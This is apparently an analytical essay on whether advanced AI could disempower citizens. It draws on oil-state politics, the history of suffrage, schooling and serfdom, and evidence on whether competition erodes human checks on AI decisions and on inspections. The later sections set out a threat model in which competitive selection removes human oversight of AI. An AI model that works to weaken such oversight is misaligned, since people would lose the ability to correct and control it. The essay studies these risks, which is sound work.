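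Guyana is the newest test and one of the most extreme. ExxonMobil announced a vast oil discovery off its coast in 2015, and oil revenues more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. Guyana's democracy was fragile, and in 2020 a defeated government refused to leave office for five months. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) conclude from interviews, official records and data on democracy that oil did not cause these problems. They blame ethnic division, winner-take-all politics and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which predate the discovery. Their case is persuasive for the 2020 crisis, which began before oil production was fully under way. But Guyana has had oil revenue for only a few years, which is too short a time to show its effects over several decades.

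Even among dictatorships, living conditions can differ widely at similar levels of oil income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

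If so, Oman's rulers could govern without taxing their people but still needed them not to rebel. This supports a broad version of the dependence premise, in which people's cooperation matters as well as their money. It also suggests that oil monarchs have had more to fear from their people than a government with advanced AI would. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to let such a government predict unrest and stop it without relying on soldiers who might refuse orders.

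### Experiments on taxpayers

Researchers cannot use national histories to isolate the effect of taxes from everything else that oil changes, so some have run experiments on whether people who pay tax demand more from their government.

The largest real-world test was in Kananga, Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studied a campaign in which the government collected property tax in a randomly chosen subset of 356 neighborhoods. Most residents had never before registered with the state or faced a formal tax demand. The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Residents also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a government meeting or submit an evaluation of the government's performance, a 31 percent increase.

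This result supports the theory, but nearly nine in ten residents of the taxed neighborhoods did not pay. Being asked to pay, or having contact with officials, may matter more than handing over money. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, points out that a first-ever tax is a sudden change in the relationship between citizens and the state. The experiment cannot show whether further taxes would increase participation again, or whether lifelong taxpayers would stop making demands if the taxes ended. Their habits and expectations might well last.

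In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) used a public awareness campaign with 1,863 Indonesian citizens to compare how people respond to taxes and to windfalls. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, Paler found that citizens were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes.

Part of the reason may be that people regard tax money as their own. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They kept the size of the budget the same but told some people that it came from local taxes and others that it came from mining. It was easier to make people feel ownership of tax revenue than of a windfall. People with little awareness of the taxes they paid also felt less ownership of tax revenue. A government that wanted citizens to watch over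 AI revenue could tell them that it belonged to them, but the Peruvian results suggest that this sense of ownership would be hard to create.

These experiments test one step in the argument, that paying taxes leads citizens to make demands of their government. They do not show that governments give in to those demands, or that a government would stop listening to its citizens if it no longer needed their money. Rulers' incentives are central to the argument about AI, and the evidence about them comes almost entirely from the history of oil states.

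### How AI profits differ from oil revenue

Whether that history is a good guide depends on how closely AI profits would resemble oil revenue.

| | Oil revenue since the 1970s | AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the source | Usually the state | Mostly private companies |
| Mobility | Reserves cannot move | Software and profits can move easily, data centers less so |
| Speed of arrival | A few years in extreme cases | Uncertain, but could affect many countries at once |
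| Main customers | Often foreigners | Businesses and consumers, at home and abroad |
| Lifespan | Runs out | No obvious end |

The most important difference between oil and AI is ownership. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little political harm when private companies kept much of the profit. AI companies today are more like the oil companies of the 1950s than like Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A government could change this by nationalizing them or taxing nearly all their profits, but until then it could not spend that money as freely as oil states spend oil revenue.

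The evidence about taxes also applies less well to AI than it first appears, because Ross's measure combined taxes on people with taxes on company profits. By that measure, a state funded by taxes on private AI companies would count as one that taxes its society, and the results would predict more democracy. The measure was reasonable when companies employed people, but it cannot show how a state would behave if its corporate taxpayers had hardly any employees.

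AI wealth may pose a different danger from oil wealth because it is more mobile. In the theory Wiens and colleagues adopt, rulers accept limits on their power to get money from people who could otherwise move or hide it. An oil field cannot leave the country, so a ruler who owns it has no need to bargain. An AI company can threaten to move its profits and future investment abroad, which would force a government to take its wishes seriously. The likely result is a state accountable to the owners of AI rather than to nobody. Citizens without shares could lose influence either way, but the process would look more like corporate capture than like an oil monarchy.

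Many countries have no major AI company. Their governments could lose wage tax revenue as foreign AI systems replaced local workers, while most of the profits went abroad. Rentier theory does not describe these states, because they would be short of money. They might need their citizens' cooperation as much as ever but have less to offer in return.

Established democracies have an advantage because they already have elections, courts and a free press, which makes them more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But people still ran most of Norway's institutions after decades of oil. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft laws, advise politicians and run public services at the same time as it changes where governments get their money. Institutions that existed before the windfall would protect people less if AI also changed how they worked.

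AI companies' need for customers would support redistribution only if the companies wanted sales to the people receiving the money enough to help fund it. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. But people need money before they can spend it, and a government that only wants revenue would lose money by giving it to them. Suppose it gives households $100, they spend it all on goods from automated companies, and it taxes those companies' profits at 25 percent. Even if the entire $100 were profit, the government would get back only $25. Companies as a group would lose sales if people had no income, but they could sell to one another, to governments or to the wealthy.

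AI is a more worrying case than oil because AI revenue has no obvious point at which it would start to decline. Countries became more democratic as their oil ran down. If people lost influence because AI revenue meant their government no longer needed their taxes, they could not count on that need returning.

### How much rich states still depend on wages

No rich democracy is close to this point yet. In the average OECD country in 2022, about half of tax revenue came from taxes that fall mainly on work, split roughly evenly between personal income taxes and social security contributions. Corporate income taxes supplied about 12 percent, and most of the rest came from taxes on consumption and property.

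That figure only roughly measures dependence on workers. It is slightly too high because personal income tax also covers pensions, dividends and other income that is not from current work. A more important error makes it too low, because people pay most consumption taxes out of their wages. Revenue from those taxes would also fall if wages collapsed and nothing replaced them.

To replace all taxes on work, the average OECD government would have to raise about five times as much from corporate profits as it does now. Corporate taxes would then provide around 60 percent of its tax revenue. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, more than 37 percent in Guyana and about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A rise in taxes from companies with few employees, alongside a fall in income tax and social security contributions from workers, would be a warning that a government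 was coming to need its people less. A rise in the corporate share alone would be a less clear warning, because companies that employ many workers also make profits.

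## Whether people gained rights because states needed them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have relied on their citizens for labor and military service as well as taxes, and that this gave states a reason to educate them and extend political rights. If so, rulers granted much of modern citizenship in return for cooperation.

Being needed is only one kind of leverage, however. Soldiers and workers have leverage because the state would lose something if they withheld their service. A crowd that could overthrow the government has leverage even if nobody wants its labor. People can also win votes and allies by organizing and persuading others. All three can occur together, as in a general strike, but AI could weaken one and leave another intact, so it matters which of them won people their rights.

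### War, taxes and bargaining

The best-known account of how states came to depend on their people is Charles Tilly's 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. European rulers fought constantly, and war required men, food and money. Rulers who failed to raise enough could lose their states. Europe had roughly 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Subjects resisted handing over what rulers demanded. Rulers crushed some of this resistance and settled the rest by granting concessions, such as representative assemblies and legal protections. When mass armies replaced hired troops after the French Revolution, rulers began bargaining with ordinary people too.

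Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly for the claim that states' reliance on their people produced more inclusive institutions, but that is only part of Tilly's account. Rulers who needed resources for war bargained where merchants and cities held most of the wealth, which led to parliaments. Where there was little commerce to tax, as in Russia and Prussia, they took recruits and food by force and gave landlords power over the peasants in return for help, which led to serfdom. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* also questions whether war made rulers extract more, arguing that leaders try to maximize their resources however much foreign competition they face.

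Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why rulers might want consent. Levi assumes that rulers collect as much revenue as they can, within the limits set by other people's bargaining power and the cost of enforcement. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so a ruler does better if most people pay without being forced. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those who don't. They are more willing to pay if they trust the ruler to keep promises and believe that others are paying too.

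In this account, taxpayers have leverage partly because enforcing taxes is costly. A government whose AI systems could observe every transaction and collect the tax due would need less consent, even from people who still had jobs. AI could therefore weaken citizens' bargaining position well before it replaced them at work.

*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) applies a similar logic to the internal structure of states. Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might develop beyond human level, summarizes the framework as a competitive filter that limits which institutions can survive. Rivalry favors technologies that make a state more competitive, whatever their effect on human welfare. Institutions that served people well may have spread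 because they also made states rich and strong, and a new technology could mean that they no longer do both.

The evidence that democracy gave states an edge is mixed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise and survival of democracy and asks how automation would affect each. One study in the review found that income per person rose by about 20 percent after countries democratized. Another, covering 132 countries over 37 years, found that autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no such link. Democracies have won a large share of their wars, perhaps partly because they choose them more carefully. Even if democracies had a clear advantage, that would not show how much of it came from treating people well. Von Knebel also expects AI to help autocrats with one of their main weaknesses, processing information.

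### Soldiers and the vote

According to von Knebel, most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni offered an explanation in 2008. A government that wants men to risk their lives can promise them benefits after the war, but it has little reason to keep the promise once the fighting stops. If the men can vote, they can hold the government to its promise. Swedish campaigners linked military service to voting with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden expanded conscription in 1901, and its parliament gave most men the vote in 1909.

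The timing also fits other explanations, because wars discredit governments and set off revolutions. And many states drafted men without enfranchising them. Russia conscripted serfs from 1705, at first for life, and did not abolish serfdom until 1861. Prussia introduced lasting conscription in 1814, but from 1849 until 1918 it gave men who paid more tax more say in elections to its parliament. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from voting.

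The idea that states granted rights in return for service explains women's suffrage even less well. Women's work had always been indispensable, so the need for it cannot explain why they gained the vote when they did. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, without a major war. Britain did so in 1918, after women had filled wartime factory jobs, but it excluded those under 30, including many who had made artillery shells. Women under 30 could not vote until 1928.

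### Fear of revolution

Fear of revolt is harder to measure than conscription, because no revolt occurs if elites make concessions in time. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead measured the threat using revolutions in other countries, which warn elites that the same could happen to them and encourage their opponents. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on the 16 largest. They gave most weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language.

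One additional revolutionary event was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. These results control for income, education, urbanization, war and other factors. An unmeasured cause could still explain them, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that it would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they measured. They also found some evidence that war triggered reform. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, extends the evidence to African transitions and Britain's Reform Act of 1832.

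People's usefulness to the state cannot easily explain this pattern. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, the Danish king hastily offered concessions, including a wider franchise, to a crowd outside the palace. Events in Paris and Vienna had not made Danish laborers more productive. But they had spread political ideas as well as fear, so the study separates the effect of danger from that of usefulness better than from that of persuasion.

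A threat does not always lead to concessions. In the model that motivates the study, an elite facing a credible threat prefers extending the vote to repression if

σ > (y_A − y_D) / (1 − β)

Here σ is what repression costs each member of the elite, y_A and y_D are what each member gets per period under autocracy and democracy, and β is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. Suppose democracy would cost each of them 1 unit per period and β is 0.95. The right-hand side is then 20. They share power if repression costs 30 units and use repression if it costs 10, even if the protesters are equally angry in both cases. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could lower σ, which would make the same protest less likely to win concessions.

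Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democratization, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more democratic than others. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, and a less direct one than Aidt and Jensen's, since unarmed crowds and mutinous soldiers have brought down many governments. Von Knebel's example of Libya is more relevant to the future, because citizens pose less of a threat to a state as its advantage in force grows. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people but still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi.

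Rights won through the threat of unrest can outlast that threat. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory, which Aidt and Franck (2015) take up, treats the vote as a credible commitment because an elite can withdraw a handout once unrest subsides but has more trouble taking back the franchise. This is somewhat reassuring for people who already have the vote and may lose their economic leverage to AI. But Italy, Germany, Spain, Portugal and Austria all abandoned democracy between the world wars, when their governments needed workers and soldiers as much as ever.

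### What public schools were for

Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, whom it needed as an educated workforce and a motivated army. But *Education or Indoctrination?* (Paglayan, 2022), one of the studies they cite for this, argues that elites often expanded schooling because mass violence had frightened them, and that they wanted schools to teach obedience.

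Paglayan compiled primary school enrollment for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Twelve had a civil war under a nondemocratic government, and before those wars an average of 20 percent of children were enrolled. Within 20 years, enrollment was 11.2 percentage points higher than if it had followed the trend in countries without a civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, so elites were probably not reacting to crises in general. Still, countries that fought civil wars may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture.

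Paglayan therefore also examined Chile, where rebels from the northern mining province of Atacama nearly defeated the government in 1859. A month after the war, President Manuel Montt told Congress that much of the disorder came from ignorance and urged it to create a national school system. Congress passed a law doing so in 1860. The government then concentrated on expanding schooling in Atacama, which Paglayan estimates would otherwise have had 26 percent fewer schools. It did much less in provinces where it had put down the revolt easily, including Coquimbo, which had a similar mining economy.

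The schools were not a concession to Atacama's rebels, who had wanted the Church out of state affairs. The new curriculum required Christian doctrine, and textbooks taught children to obey. Prussia, whose schools many countries copied, had similar aims. Frederick II worried that village children who learned too much would "rush off to the cities and want to become secretaries or clerks".

These findings support the dependence premise only in that states needed obedience, and that need depended on the limits of force. France passed its major school law in 1833, after members of the National Guard had joined the rioters they were supposed to control, and Chile invested least in schools where repression had worked. A government with reliable automated police would have less reason to win over the next generation. It might also find AI-made media a cheaper way to teach obedience than schools.

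The benign reading has stronger support in East Asia. Paglayan accepts that governments there expanded schooling in the 1950s to support industrialization, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that such investment helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. Paglayan studies what governments intended, not whether it worked, and schools meant to teach obedience also gave children the ability to read political pamphlets. But economic need did not reliably produce schools. England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind much of Europe in primary education.

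In the United States, the vote came before mass public schooling. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for common schools began. After the Civil War, newly enfranchised Black citizens pressed southern states into founding school systems. Those states had depended on Black workers for generations without educating them, but now the workers could vote.

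### When scarce workers lost their freedom

If being needed brings rights, workers should gain most when they are scarce. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. England's rulers tried to stop wages from rising and defeated a peasant revolt in 1381. But landlords kept competing for tenants, and serfdom had largely disappeared in England by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, though, landlords tied peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. The comparison is rough, because the plague's toll in the east is less certain and serfdom tightened there long afterwards.

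In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar explained why scarce labor could lead to bondage. Where land is plentiful, a free peasant can farm alone, so a landlord must pay at least what the peasant would earn that way and makes little from hired labor. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work themselves cannot all coexist. In Russia, the state preserved the landowners by ending the peasants' freedom to leave. Domar acknowledged that England after the plague was a problem for the hypothesis, since labor was scarce there too and serfdom did not return.

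In a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, so employers gain more by forcing them to work hard. But scarcity also improves workers' alternatives, such as a job in a town or with another landlord, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Coercion rises in the model if the first effect is larger than the second. An employer who needs workers therefore has reasons both to treat them well and to coerce them, and much depends on whether they can leave.

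Slavery is the extreme case of people being needed without having rights. In 1860 the United States held nearly four million people in slavery, and cotton, most of which they grew, made up more than half of the country's exports. Slaveholders depended on their labor and fought to keep them enslaved for that reason. In Haiti, enslaved people were just as necessary to the sugar plantations, and they gained their freedom by defeating the French army.

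Full automation would remove this motive for coercion by making people's work worthless, but it would also remove a slave owner's interest in keeping them alive.

### People who do not work

Retired people and many people with severe disabilities keep their rights even though employers don't need their labor. Pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. If decent treatment depended on usefulness, we would expect governments to have abandoned these groups.

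Defenders of the dependence premise can reply that workers protect pensioners and disabled people. Working voters have parents, may have disabled children and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that mistreated pensioners would antagonize the people whose work and taxes it relies on. If AI replaced everyone's work, the government would no longer rely on these voters either.

The Nazi killing of disabled patients gives this reply some support. The government began killing patients in institutions in 1939, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on the nation. It had gassed about 70,000 by August 1941, when Hitler halted the gassings after growing unrest among relatives and public protest by clergy. The regime wanted to keep the public's support during the war. But doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and drug overdoses, so the anger of people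 the state needed gave patients only limited protection.

The reply is less convincing for democracies, where pensioners can vote. Nearly 30 percent of Japan's population is over 65, and politicians there compete for older people's votes whether or not those people work. Explaining this by usefulness requires assuming that a government honors ballots only because it still needs enough of the voters. That assumption is the dependence premise itself, so it cannot be evidence for the premise.

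| Group | Others needed their work | Could leave or refuse | Had votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English peasants after the Black Death | Yes | Increasingly | No | Serfdom faded |
| Russian peasants in the 1600s | Yes | Less and less | No | Serfdom tightened |
| Enslaved people in the United States, 1860 | Yes | Rarely | No | No legal freedom until the Civil War |
| Pensioners in rich democracies today | Mostly not | Little to withhold | Yes | Full civil rights and an income |

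Being useful was clearly not enough to gain people rights. Some groups had rights without being useful, at least in societies where other people worked. Usefulness helped when people could withhold what they supplied, and when forcing them was harder than making concessions. No one knows whether an entire population could keep its rights without being useful. The historical record fits the stronger version of the dependence premise much less well than the weaker one, in which votes and purchases matter as well as need.

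The weaker version still leaves reason for concern, because AI could affect the other kinds of leverage too. The surveillance and weapons that would protect a government from its citizens could also make small groups more dangerous if they obtained them. The effect on organizing is the hardest to predict, because AI can help a tenants' union draft a legal challenge in an afternoon but can also help a ministry identify the union's members before they meet. Pensioners can be secure without being useful or dangerous, but their security depends on elections that the government cannot ignore.

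## Whether competition removes human oversight

Firms and governments that no longer needed people could still choose to keep them in charge. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at "a significant competitive disadvantage" and perhaps unable to compete at all. AI systems should eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so companies would lose more and more by waiting for a person to approve each one.

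Part of the disadvantage of employing people would come from the law. Employers pay taxes on wages and have to meet minimum pay and safety standards, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. Governments could narrow that part of the gap by taxing or regulating human and AI labor more evenly.

A company can also keep human oversight after AI systems take over the work. A retailer could let an AI system choose every supplier and still have a manager review the choices each evening and cancel orders if necessary. The retailer pays the manager's salary, waits longer to place orders, and loses money whenever the manager overrules a good decision, but it saves money whenever the manager catches a bad one. The review puts the retailer at a competitive disadvantage only if it costs more than it saves. A review that saves money now may stop doing so as AI systems make fewer mistakes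 that a person could spot.

### What selection requires

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can shape an industry even if nobody in it knows what works. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where there will still be traffic. Similarly, firms with little human oversight could take over a market even if none of their managers set out to reduce human control.

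Alchian also pointed out that a firm survives by making positive profits, not necessarily the highest possible ones. A company that pays for careful checking can stay in business as long as its revenue covers the cost. It may fail if rivals that don't pay for checking push prices below what it needs to cover its costs, or if its investors leave for those rivals.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary theory to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differential fitness. For selection to reduce oversight, firms must differ in how much they check their AI systems, they must keep their habits or pass them on, and those that check less must grow faster. Hendrycks expects selection to act quickly on AI systems because developers can copy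 and modify them far faster than organisms reproduce.

The three conditions for natural selection do not determine which trait spreads. If customers abandon firms after serious accidents, careful firms may grow faster, and selection will then spread human oversight. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will mostly reward handing control to AI, but that is a claim about present incentives and does not follow from evolutionary theory.

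Allan Dafoe makes a similar argument about whole societies in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thinks military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions a society can keep, and that societies have more choice where competition is weak. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two centuries while they faced little threat from abroad. They opened two ports within a year after American warships arrived in 1853.

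Competition between states now seldom destroys the losers. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. A country that insisted on human control would be more likely to lose influence or copy its rivals under pressure than to disappear.

### How long selection takes

Suppose that firms with little oversight start with 5 percent of a market, and that their sales grow faster than those of careful firms by a fixed proportion, *a*, every year. The ratio of their market share to the careful firms' share is then multiplied by 1 + *a* each year. It starts at 1 to 19 and has to reach 19 to 1 for them to hold 95 percent of the market, which is a 361-fold increase. The number of years this takes is

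t = ln 361 / ln(1 + a)

| Yearly growth advantage | Years to reach half the market | Years to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 297 |
| 5% | 60 | 121 |
| 10% | 31 | 62 |
| 20% | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 7 | 15 |

Competition favors less oversight in every row, but the time available to respond varies widely. A society with 297 years would have many chances to change its rules, whereas 32 years is shorter than most careers. Evidence that competition favors less oversight therefore does not show that the pressure is strong enough to matter.

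Accidents could cancel the advantage of firms with little oversight. If these firms also have about a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that closes them, an advantage of 2 percent disappears. For an advantage of 20 percent to disappear, that chance would have to be one in six.

Imitation could speed up the change much more than growth does. Suppose the growth advantage is only 2 percent, but each year firms that account for 5 percent of the remaining careful business drop their checks. Firms with little oversight would then hold 95 percent of the market after about 46 years instead of 297. Even with no growth advantage, imitation at that rate would take only 57 years. Managers would only need to believe that less oversight is profitable, even without evidence. They could also copy firms with more oversight, for instance after a rival's disaster.

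Evidence on productivity suggests that a great deal of inefficiency persists in markets. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a research review by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, the gap is more than five to one. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but many are still in business at any given time.

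The same review finds that the plants at the bottom are not always the same ones, so the gap is weaker evidence that careful firms can survive than its size suggests. In typical estimates, 60 to 80 percent of a plant's lead or deficit remains a year later, so about half of it disappears within one to three years. A firm might find it harder to survive a permanent cost, such as human review of every decision, than a few bad years.

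The strength of selection also depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Syverson's earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which trucks cannot carry far before it hardens, found smaller productivity gaps in areas with more plants close together. The weakest plants in those areas were also more productive than the weakest plants elsewhere, presumably because worse ones could not survive. Customers of an online service can often switch to a supplier on another continent, so selection may be stronger among AI-run services than among factories.

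Efficiency is only one way for a company to survive, however. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson found in 2008 that whether a manufacturing plant stayed open depended more on demand for its products than on its technical efficiency. A company could charge more if customers trusted its work because people checked it. It is unknown how often the higher price would cover the cost of checking, and productivity data cannot settle the question because they do not record how firms supervise their decisions.

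### When customers pay for a lenient check

Some businesses sell inspections, and competition can affect how strict they are. In New York State, private garages test whether vehicles meet emissions standards. Most drivers want their car to pass, and the state limits what a garage can charge, so garages have a reason to compete by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

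The second result matters more here because it shows that the penalty for strictness grows with competition. The comparison is observational, and places with many garages may differ from other places in ways the data do not capture. Still, the mechanism can operate in an industry that starts out honest, as long as drivers prefer garages that let them pass.

Credit rating agencies face a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and then a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries in which Fitch had grown by different amounts. As Fitch's share increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less accurately. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues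 reexamined the pattern and attributed it to differences between industries that the original analysis had not controlled for, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from garages.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. The state required factories to have independent auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement at 473 factories. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements,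 and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, which suggests that their pollution had depended on how much they could get away with. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more honestly under the new one, so the results do not simply reflect better auditors. Because the trial changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

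In all three markets, the customer gains from a lenient verdict and most of the harm falls on others, such as people who breathe the air or buy the bonds. The same is true of many checks on AI, including tests of whether a model could help an attacker. It is less true of a retailer reviewing its own suppliers, because a bad choice hurts the retailer. Competition should therefore erode checks that protect outsiders sooner than checks that protect the firm, unless a regulator or court makes the firm pay for harm to others.

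### Industries that kept their checks

Aviation has combined severe competition with strict human oversight for decades. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978. Airlines undercut one another and many went bankrupt, but the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and set rules for maintenance. An autopilot can handle most of a typical flight, yet US rules require at least two pilots on a scheduled airliner. Because this rule applies to every airline, none can undercut the others by saving a pilot's salary.

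Those rules did not remove the pressure. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus model. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the rivalry with Airbus had pushed Boeing to cut costs and hold to its schedule, and that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. This market penalty for poor oversight came only after the deaths, and Boeing remained one of only two major makers of large airliners.

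Competition spread California's stricter vehicle standards. A federal law of 1967 allowed California to set its own emissions limits, and since 1977 other states have been able to adopt them. Carmakers met the limits because they did not want to lose the largest car market in the country. National standards often followed. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". It depends on a government controlling access to customers whom sellers need, and on inspectors being able to test the product.

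A large market could similarly require that a person be able to reverse certain AI decisions, wherever the developer was based. Inspectors would find this harder to verify than exhaust fumes, because a company can employ a reviewer who approves everything. Such rules also depend on continued political support. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking federal permission for three of California's newer vehicle rules, including its phase-out of new gasoline cars.

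These industries show that competition does not have to remove human checks, but they kept those checks mainly because governments required every competitor to have them. They offer less reassurance about rivalry between states, which have no higher authority to impose such a requirement.

### Resistance and conflict

Whether governments will impose such requirements on AI depends partly on public demand. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback and leave out conflict and mobilization. This objection also applies to the model above, which treats the growth advantage as fixed. If displaced workers organize and win rules that make unsupervised AI more expensive, the advantage shrinks as the process advances and could become negative.

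Jedlička cites two examples of workers resisting machines: the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots of the 1830s, in which farm laborers destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that such resistance may grow, because the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals who are better placed to organize than the machine-breakers were.

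The two English cases turned out differently. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers suppressed the Luddites. The farm laborers also suffered harsh punishment, but in *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Aidt and Franck found that the riots also helped reformers win seats in the election that led to the Reform Act of 1832. Farmers did mechanize threshing later in the century, but the resistance had delayed it and contributed to political change, which is roughly what Jedlička's argument needs.

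People might also organize in defense of AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of employees, suppliers and service firms whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth, opposed by groups that have lost jobs or autonomy to AI. The outcome could differ between countries, since the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as the "global and permanent" loss in the 2025 paper.

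Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies' lobbying and publicity would weaken the opposition just as it became most necessary. They add that state influence over culture, strengthened by AI, might make it harder for people to coordinate. A country that restrained its companies might also fall behind countries that did not.

This reply is strongest if companies gain political power before most people notice a loss, and weakest if layoffs arrive suddenly while elections and unions still work. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias. The critique gives good reason to expect a more turbulent course than the 2025 paper describes, but no particular reason to expect that people would win.

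### How AI developers behaved in late 2026

Companies that build AI are a useful test of competitive pressure, because many of their leaders and staff say they want to go more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. They know the pressure firsthand, although blaming rivals is also a convenient way for a company to explain its own speed.

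Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the files that make up the model. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

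Anthropic is delaying one training run but has not stopped its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates this will postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

These two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic could lose sales and part of its lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changed when the field as a whole reached dangerous capabilities. The delay shows that a company near the front can choose to give up some time, as Alchian's point about positive profits would suggest. It doesn't show that a company could afford to wait a year, or that one already falling behind would wait at all.

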